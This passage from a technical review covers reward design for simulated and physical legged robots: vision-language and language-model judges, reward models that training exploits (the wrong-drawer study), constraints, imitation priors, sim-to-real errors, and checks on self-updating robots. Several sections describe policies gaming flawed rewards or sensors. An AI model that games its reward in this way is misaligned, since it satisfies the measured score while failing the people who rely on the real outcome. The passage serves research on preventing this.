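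Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. ERA-U's lead over REvolve was apparently too small to be clear, but ERA-U ranked above every other published method. The order was the same without the four tasks used for development. A vision-language model can therefore replace the score during the search and still produce policies that score well, at least on this mixture of tasks.

On the humanoid tasks, "score" means HumanoidBench's own reward when ERA-S ranks candidates, but forward speed in the final comparison, where the two ERA methods tied on the walking task. HumanoidBench's reward gives credit for some very strange behaviour, and the vision-language model rated completion rather than naturalness, so neither method directly favoured a natural gait. No method in the study consistently succeeded with natural movement on HumanoidBench or Assistax.

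In one configuration, a program tested before training whether each reward gave an expert's behaviour more points than random behaviour. The researchers removed this check, which had rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. It was useless in much the same way as the gate that passed every stage of Bora's failed leg lift.

In this kind of search, the vision-language model judges policies only between training runs. A person could do that job for a single search, since watching 40 policies at a minute per clip takes 40 minutes. The study's main results needed about 1,500 searches, or up to 60,000 clips, which would take a person up to 1,000 hours to watch. An automatic judge is therefore much more useful for comparing many methods than for designing one robot's reward.

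### What two raters saw

To check the scores against human judgement, two of the study's researchers rated 257 clips for completion and most of those clips for naturalness as well. On the clips both raters saw, their rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

These figures come from only 24 and 17 shared clips. A standard approximation gives a plausible range of about 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness, so the true difference could be small. The raters also had more experience with the tasks than most people, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. When they unknowingly rated the same clip twice, their two ratings correlated at 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness, so part of the disagreement about naturalness may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

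The correlation between human completion ratings and the benchmark score varied widely across the four collections.

| Collection | Clips | Correlation with score | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The averages suggest different problems in the last two rows, although the rows look similar. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the score because the robot held a plausible pose and people couldn't tell whether its tool was touching the right place. Better pictures would help with this. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were lower than the score because the reward favoured upright, forward-moving behaviour that they didn't regard as walking or crawling, so a better reward would help.

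The study also measured how far the vision-language model's ratings were from the score. For poor and middling policies, the model was about as close as the human raters. For high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. If this pattern is real, the model is a less useful judge for better policies, which could limit how far a search can improve them. The estimate is uncertain, however, and because the score is flawed, a rating that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

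### Why video hides force

A model judging from images can miss excessive force, such as the more than 3 kilonewtons with which a simulated robot pressed on a patient while scratching an itch. Many simulators treat contact like a stiff spring, so a harder push moves the two surfaces slightly further into each other. If each millimetre takes 1,000 newtons, a gentle touch of 10 newtons moves the tool 0.01 millimetres into the arm, and 3,000 newtons moves it 3 millimetres. In a picture of the whole patient, both look like a tool resting on an arm, and the simulated patient doesn't cry out as a real one would.

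Sampling so few frames makes this worse. The vision-language model received 20 frames from each 1,000-step recording, or one every 50 steps. The frames would miss a dangerous ten-step push four times out of five. If a walking simulation runs at 50 steps per second, the model gets one frame per second, which is too few to show how the feet alternate.

The simulator computes the contact force at every step, so a written reward term can penalise it directly, or a program can pass the number to the judge. The study recommends giving vision-language models any measurements that the task depends on, and ERA-U already gives its judge some simulator data. Someone must still decide in advance which measurements matter. During the study, the automatic judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this when they watched the clips, and the researchers rendered them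 again.

### A language model as the rater during training

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated Unitree Go2 using preference comparisons from a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model compares two movements using numbers that describe the robot's state at evenly spaced moments in each, rather than camera footage.

GPT-5-mini judges separately which of two movements follows the speed command better, which is more stable and which is smoother. The program queries the model several times and takes the majority answer. A neural network then learns three scores from these answers, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for human comparisons. The learning system updates this network once for every hundred policy updates, so the language model doesn't slow training much.

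The total score $\sigma$ is a weighted sum of the three, and the robot's reward is the change in that total from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

This has the form of potential-based shaping, but without a task reward. As with Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid, the changes don't cancel completely, which leaves a small ordinary reward for $\sigma$. Since there is no other reward, this small one determines which policy is best.

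Chen and colleagues report results equal to or better than those of an expert-written reward, which closely resembles ANYmal's, on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. The comparison measured how well the robot followed its commands, adjusted for terrain difficulty. It therefore shows that a robot can learn to walk at the right speed from a language model's preferences, but not that the gait looks good or would work on hardware.

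The claim that this eliminates task-specific reward engineering is also too strong. The prompts specify a steady body height, little vertical motion, slow rolling and pitching, and small changes in action. Most of these quantities appear in ANYmal's formula. The researchers also set the weights of the three scores by hand and gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles to prevent stumbling. The designer still decides what to reward but can describe it in words instead of equations.

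### Reward models trained on robot video

Other researchers train general-purpose reward models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on recordings of real robots. Its own model, RoboReward-8B, had the best overall accuracy, although some of the others were much larger. The paper reports that models with higher accuracy on recordings produced better policies when used to train robots.

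However, higher accuracy may not be enough. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and wrongly opened the drawer above in another 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points, under three rewards.

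| Source of the reward | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with all three. Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures in that test were robots that opened nothing, which were easy to recognise. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

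To see why training increases both outcomes, suppose the algorithm may move only a limited distance from the original policy. In the ideal case, the share of each outcome changes according to

$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. The scores below are invented, the starting shares are close to the real ones, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

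| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 0.80 | 17% | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.75 | 14% | 25% |
| Neither | 0.20 | 69% | 41% |

The reward model ranks the correct drawer highest, but choosing the wrong drawer still becomes more common because it scores far above the failures it replaces. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements in a stacking task would have the same problem. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

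The problem also appeared on a physical arm. After training with Robometer in simulation, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, up from 8.3%, while its success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

These experiments used robot arms, but a similar failure seems likely in walking. A robot that covers ground while dragging a leg looks far more successful than one that has fallen over. If a reward model gives dragging nearly the same score as clean walking, training could make both more common.

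*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same movement when the instruction is paraphrased. Rewards computed from a written formula don't change with the wording of the instruction.

### Does stronger search help?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers the untested hypothesis that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

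Searching over more policies can improve behaviour while widening the gap between score and real quality. As a simple model, suppose a policy's score is its real quality plus the points it gains from loopholes, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of eight policies is then, on average, 1.0 above the mean in quality and 1.0 above it in loophole points. For the best of 40, both figures rise to 1.5, so the selected policy is better on average, but its score also overstates the improvement by more. If quality reaches its limit before loophole points do, further gains in score can come only from loopholes.

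The drawer experiment and Eureka's humanoid both fit this pattern, because the signal that guided training or selection left out something people cared about. In the drawer experiment, success and wrong-drawer failures rose together. When the simulator's own measure of completion supplied the reward instead, success rose by more and wrong-drawer failures hardly increased. Eureka's humanoid ran faster with the reward chosen by the metric, but people liked its gait less.

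The human ratings provide some evidence against the prediction. On average, they differed from the score by about the same amount for low-, middle- and high-scoring policies, whereas a widening gap should have made the difference grow. But the ratings concern completion, while the prediction is about naturalness, and the clips came from different tasks.

On current evidence, stronger search should help with tasks like those in Meta-World, where the score and human judgement mostly agree. It is less likely to help with humanoid walking, where the raters gave almost every clip the lowest mark for naturalness. A fair test would have independent raters compare gaits from weak and strong searches on a task where at least some of the robots walk normally.

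## Which safeguards help when nobody is watching, in simulation and on hardware?

Skalse and colleagues saw two ways to stop a robot from exploiting a flawed reward: limiting the policies it may use, or limiting the optimisation. Researchers have developed several safeguards along these lines. None needs a person to watch the training, but each requires somebody to supply something beforehand, such as a torque limit or a recording of good walking.

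### A limit instead of a weight

A designer who wants low torques usually adds a penalty to the reward and chooses its weight. The alternative is a constraint, which is a limit kept separate from the reward. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect every limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

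Here $J_R$ is the policy's average return, $J_{C_i}$ is its average total for a cost such as torque, and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost.

The earlier example of standing, walking and hopping shows how a limit differs from a penalty. The invented sums of squared torques were 2,500 for standing, 7,500 for walking and 10,000 for hopping. A torque penalty at ten times its published weight made standing the best choice, because every reduction in torque raised the score. Suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a limit of 8,000. Hopping breaks the limit, but standing and walking don't, and walking scores far higher because of its speed. Reducing torque further no longer raises the score, so standing still has no advantage. The designer can still choose a bad limit. Steady walking would break a limit of 5,000, although a robot that walked half the time and stood for the other half would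 meet it exactly on average.

A common way to enforce a limit is the Lagrangian method, which trains the policy on

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a penalty weight, but the program adjusts it during training. The program raises $\lambda$ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, once the robot is within the limit.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) considered such methods sensitive to their settings and often unstable. They instead used a barrier, an extra penalty that grows steeply as the policy approaches a limit. An untrained robot breaks most limits, so they began training with looser ones based on what the current policy could manage.

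Researchers trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to cross difficult terrain, adjusting only one of the reward's three coefficients. They estimate that tuning an ordinary walking reward with ten or more terms often takes several months.

The designer still has to specify more than ten constraints, which replace the missing reward terms. But limits are easier to set than weights because they have physical units. A program can read the maximum joint angle or speed from the robot's description file, and the number means the same thing on a heavier robot. Torque weights are much harder to carry over, as the tenfold difference between ANYmal's and the A1's showed. Some constraints, such as one that requires a trot, still depend on the designer's taste.

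In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used constraints to limit the energy use of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, and its departures from a reference motion. They report that the robot used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with a weighted penalty, and about 6 times less than one run by a model predictive controller. It also stretched its knees more, stepped more lightly and shook less. Of the four constraint methods they compared, the Lagrangian one used the least energy and trained stably, despite Kim and colleagues' general complaint.

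Huang and colleagues still had to find a good energy limit by changing it in small steps, but searching for one number in physical units is easier than balancing several weights that affect one another. The factor of 2.3 also depends on how good the weights in the penalised version were.

Constraints as Terminations is a simpler method that leaves the training algorithm unchanged. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that the method turns constraint violations into random endings of the episode. If a robot earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 100 points, so a 10% chance of ending the episode reduces that by about 10 points. Like a rule that ends the episode after a fall, this works only if continuing earns the robot a positive reward.

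Ending an episode early can also distort a limit on its total cost. A robot that falls after one second stops adding to its costs, so it can appear safer than one that walks for 20 seconds. *LOCU* (2026), which introduces another constraint method, therefore freezes fallen robots in its simulated walking experiments and lets the episode continue.

*LOCU* also describes how to set such limits. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations and divides it by $1 - \gamma$. For violations in 2% of steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2. In a 20-second episode at fifty steps per second, 2% amounts to 0.4 seconds. The limit allows the robot to use all of that time for one violent movement, which might break a gear. A limit on an average can miss a short, severe fault, as Bora's average joint error did.

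Constraints also don't cover faults that nobody listed. A constraint on the waist's range of motion would not have prevented the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid, because the joint rested at its limit without exceeding it.

### Speed first, energy second

Energy use is an attractive thing to limit because many ugly gaits waste energy. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, point out that a robot with an ordinary energy penalty can score well by using little energy and neglecting its task. They therefore put the task first and looked for the policy with the lowest energy use $F$ among those that do the task as well as possible:

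$$\min_{\pi}\; F(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

Nobody knows the best possible task score in advance, so the program trains two policies side by side, one on the task alone and the other on $\alpha J - F$. Whenever the second policy scores lower than the first on the task, the program raises $\alpha$, which gives the task more weight.

In simulation, a Unitree Go1 trained to run as fast as possible reached 2.86 metres per second with this method, 2.12 with no energy term, and only 1.37 to 1.64 with eight fixed penalty weights.

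An energy objective can't raise the top speed the robot is capable of, so training on speed alone must have got stuck at 2.12. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that the changing weight helped the search. The largest fixed weight was 200 times the smallest but reduced speed only slightly more, which a simple trade-off between speed and energy wouldn't explain. Each setting had only three training runs.

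On a physical Go1, the new policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the test ended. A policy with a fixed penalty reached about 1.5 metres per second. The researchers did not run the faster policy trained without an energy term on the robot, because its behaviour in simulation looked unsafe. The hardware test therefore compared the new method with one of the slower alternatives. It also depended on a person inspecting the policies after training, since neither speed nor return had ruled that policy out.

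The method still requires choosing some weights. The researchers started the energy weight at 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others. They also had to add a survival bonus to the energy formula, because otherwise the robot could have saved energy by ending the episode early. Another policy, trained with only speed tracking and energy in the reward, learned to keep its feet on the ground longer at low speeds and to gallop at top speed. The objective doesn't distinguish between gaits that use the same energy, even if one lands harder or looks worse.

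### Showing the robot how to walk

A designer who cares about appearance can give the robot an example to copy. In *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot*, Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023) trained three policies for a simulated humanoid. The first earned reward only for copying a reference motion, the second for copying it and following commands, and the third had no reference. An optimiser had computed the reference motion from a full physics model of the robot.

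Fifty-one people, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, watched videos of the three gaits and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers also pushed each robot 300 times in each of three ways while it was commanded to stand still.

| | Copying only | Copying and commands | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (median) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Coordination of legs and upper body (median) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
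| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Energy cost of walking | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The two policies with a reference looked better and used less energy, but they fell more often. Chaikovskaya and colleagues describe the mixed policy as almost as robust as the one without a reference. That matches the results for twisting pushes, but in the other two tests the mixed policy recovered little more than half as often as the one without a reference.

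The copying reward helps explain the falls. For joint angles $q_i$ and reference angles $q_i^*$, it is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (q_i - q_i^*)^2}{0.2}\right)$$

The robot earns 32% of the copying reward if all 23 joints are off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and 1% if they are off by 0.2 radians. To recover from a push, it has to move far from the reference, and it loses nearly all of this reward while it does.

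The ratings are good evidence that a reference motion can improve how a gait looks, though the study included only one gait per method. Copying was also not the only difference between the policies, since the mixed policy had a much larger reward weight on following speed commands than the policy without a reference. The published medians are not whole numbers, as the median of 51 whole-number ratings would be, so they must involve some averaging.

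The mixed policy also needed its copying weight tuned. When it was too low, the robot collected its speed reward without learning the natural gait. When it was too high, the robot coped badly with uneven ground and pushes.

Escontrela and colleagues (2022) proposed adversarial motion priors as a substitute for complex reward functions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's movements from short reference clips, and the robot receives a style reward when the discriminator fails to distinguish them. This reward doesn't require the robot to match a clip moment by moment, and it can replace many separate terms for posture and foot placement.

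Xing and colleagues compared this approach with a walking reward of 21 hand-tuned terms on a simulated Unitree Go2. The reference clips came from their planning controller. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, the policy with the motion prior had a typical speed error of 0.071 metres per second, while the policy trained with the 21-term reward had an error of 0.091. The policy with the motion prior recovered from every sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but at 1.5 metres per second it recovered from only one push in ten from the left and none from the right.

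On the physical robot, the policy with the motion prior shuffled its feet, while the 21-term policy walked stably but put its feet down hard. So the motion prior was a good substitute for the 21 terms in simulation but not on hardware. However, the researchers were promoting a different method and only tested an off-the-shelf motion prior informally, so a carefully tuned one might do better. Even a good prior covers only what is in its clips, which show how a leg moves but not how much force the motor may use or how to recover from a push they don't include.

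The reference itself can also be wrong, as in Bora's failed leg lift, and changing the reward didn't fix that failure. The robot couldn't follow the reference without falling, which carried a large penalty. It therefore learned to keep both feet on the ground, a movement it could perform that still scored close to the reference. Bora explains that extra reward terms can change which of the robot's possible movements counts as closest, but can't enable it to perform a movement that is physically beyond it.

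A designer can check for this before training by testing whether the robot's centre of mass lies above the supporting foot in every pose held on one leg. Each degree of tilt in the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so correcting the 21-centimetre offset needed

21 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 22 degrees

Bora used a tilt of 20 degrees. He also proposes adding the corrected reference directly to the motor commands, so a policy that outputs zeros already performs the lift and only has to learn corrections. A policy that had to find the tilt from the reward alone reached only 1 to 3 degrees. References from human motion capture mostly avoid the problem because a person has performed them, though a robot with different proportions may still need a different motion.

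### The written reward as evidence

Limits and examples help only with things the designer thought of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tried to protect a robot from the effects of what the designer forgot. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume only that it works well in the situations the designer had in mind. The robot then works out which other rewards would have led to equally good behaviour in those situations.

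Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map with two routes to a goal. One crosses six squares of gravel, and the other crosses two of gravel and two of grass. The written reward is −1 per square of gravel and −3 per square of grass, so the robot takes the gravel route, which totals −6 rather than −8. The map has no ice, and the written reward for ice is −1 by default.

Now consider four possible true rewards, all equally likely at first. Gravel is worth −1 in all of them. To keep the example small, assume that the designer either writes a reward that leads to the gravel route or one that leads to the grass route. The probability of choosing the gravel route is

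$$\frac{e^{R^*(\text{gravel route})}}{e^{R^*(\text{gravel route})} + e^{R^*(\text{grass route})}}$$

where $R^*$ is the return under the true reward. Bayes' rule then gives the last column of the table.

| True value of grass | True value of ice | Chance of writing a gravel-route reward | Probability after seeing the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −3 | −5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
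| −1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot can now be fairly confident that grass is bad, but it has learned nothing about ice from the written value of −1, because no route on the test map crossed ice.

Later, the robot can take a short route over three squares of gravel and one of ice, or a detour over seven squares of gravel. The robot loses 7 points on the detour. It loses 4 on the short route if ice is harmless and 8 if it isn't, or 6 on average. A robot that follows the written reward takes the short route, and so does one that plans for the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which makes it take the detour.

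In an experiment on grid maps, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also included 5% lava. The cautious robot largely avoided the lava, even when it received only raw measurements of each square, with no label for lava. The task was much harder when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the goal.

In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the goal. The robot had no evidence about which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it went to a goal that both detected.

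The robot's caution can also make it miss something good, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer instead, which again requires a person. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan later used the same model of a fallible designer to choose test roads for a simulated car. Both that method and inverse reward design are hard to apply to a learned walking policy, because each candidate reward needs a separate training run.

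### When the simulator is wrong

A policy trained in simulation faces unfamiliar conditions on a physical robot. The motors are weaker than simulated at some speeds, sensor readings arrive late, and the joints flex. A policy can therefore score very well in simulation with movements that make the real robot fall.

One common error concerns motor strength. An electric motor produces less torque the faster it turns. Mahankali and colleagues modelled this for the Go1 with a limit of

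$$\tau_{\max} = 33\left(1 - \frac{|\dot q|}{\dot q_{\max}}\right)$$

newton metres, where $\dot q$ is the speed of the joint and $\dot q_{\max}$ its maximum. At half its top speed, the joint can supply only 16.5 newton metres. If the simulator allowed 33 at any speed, a policy could learn to catch itself with a fast, forceful leg movement that the real motor can't perform.

Delays also cause falls by making a braking torque amplify the motion. Suppose the robot's body rocks back and forth, and the policy brakes it with a torque proportional to its speed. If the torque arrives $d$ seconds late and the body rocks at $f$ cycles per second, the share of the braking effect that remains is $\cos(2\pi f d)$. For a delay of 20 milliseconds, this is 97% at two cycles per second, 31% at ten and −31% at fifteen. A negative share means that the torque adds to the rocking, so the robot shakes harder until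 it falls or damages a joint, even though the same policy was stable in a simulator without the delay.

Smoothness terms matter so much on hardware because a penalty on abrupt changes in action favours slow corrections, which still work when they arrive slightly late. Torque penalties leave the motors some reserve and limit heating. In the Go1's energy formula, heating grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. A torque penalty also covers a joint that pushes against its stop, like the twisted waist. A penalty on mechanical power alone would miss this, because a joint that doesn't move does no mechanical work.

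Some protections are easier to write as rules. Mahankali and colleagues ended a simulated episode whenever the robot used more than 800 watts in a single step, because the physical Go1 could draw enough power at high commanded speeds to trigger its emergency stop. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) keeps separate limits for training and deployment, so an engineer can adjust the limits for the real robot later.

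In *Reward Design*, the company Menlo describes training the legs of its Asimov robot and says that reward changes alone did not make the walking policy usable. According to Menlo, the policy also needed more accurate models of the motors and sensor timing, and inputs that matched what the real robot could measure. Menlo gives no comparison to let others check this. The claim is plausible, however, because a smoothness penalty makes a policy tolerate a delay without giving it any information about the delay's length. Domain randomization, which DrEureka automates, instead prepares the policy for a range of possible errors.

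### When the robot measures its own reward

Training directly on the physical robot avoids simulator errors, but every fall then happens to a real machine. Bohlinger and Peters' simulated humanoids fell hundreds of times per run even with the better settings. The reward is also less reliable on hardware because the robot has to estimate its own speed.

Some estimation errors arise whatever the robot does. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, a stationary robot that estimates its speed by adding up its measured accelerations over time will estimate after ten seconds that it is moving at 0.5 metres per second.

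Errors that the robot can cause are more dangerous, because training can reinforce them. Suppose a hard footfall slows the body at 80 metres per second squared for a hundredth of a second, reducing its speed by 0.8 metres per second. If the sensor can't measure more than 40 metres per second squared, it records a loss of only 0.4 metres per second. Every such step adds a false 0.4 metres per second to the estimated speed, so a robot rewarded for that estimate could learn to stamp.

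A designer could borrow an idea from the experiment with two sensors and reward the robot only for the lower of two independent speed estimates. This would help as long as the same movement doesn't inflate both estimates.

The problem could become more common if robots continue learning after deployment. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this approach, describes a robot that follows a fixed policy in the short term and updates itself over hours or months. Every proposed update must fall within a set of permitted changes. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems don't explicitly ensure that updates preserve abilities needed for safety. Most safeguards also don't cover updates that concern the robot's body, such as a new calibration.

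### Checking an update before accepting it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, developed a way to check such updates automatically. Their program learns a reward model from early experience that contains no hacking. It then handles each new piece of experience as follows:

1. It compares the reward the robot received with the model's prediction. If they are close, it accepts the experience.
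2. If not, it makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It tries out both resulting policies and scores them with the reward model and return estimates it already had.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, a simulated sensor fault gave the four-legged Ant a bonus when it moved forward with hard ground contact. Under ordinary training, the robot learned to pursue the bonus. Under the check, a copy that had learned from the bonus was worse at moving forward and scored lower by the old standard, so the program rejected the experience.

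The method performed about as well as training on the true reward across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks. The researchers also proved a guarantee that depends on how accurate the scores are. If each score is within 5 points of the true return, the program will always reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than 10 points.

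When Opryshko and colleagues kept the early reward model fixed and removed the check, performance matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection seems to come from the clean early data. But this simpler version failed badly where the fixed model contained errors. In one Ant run, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its actual performance collapsed.

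The check also can't detect a flaw that was in the reward from the beginning. If dragging a leg has always earned as much as clean walking, the model predicts that reward correctly, and the first step accepts the experience without comparison. The check misses a twisted waist for the same reason if no reward term covers it.

On a physical robot, the check would need a model that predicts how each copy will behave. For the robot tasks, the researchers used the simulator as that model. In one of the grid tasks, a program waters tomatoes. Stepping into a bucket made all the tomatoes look watered, and the check worked only when its model tracked their true state. A stamping robot would likewise need a model of its true speed, which its faulty sensor can't provide.
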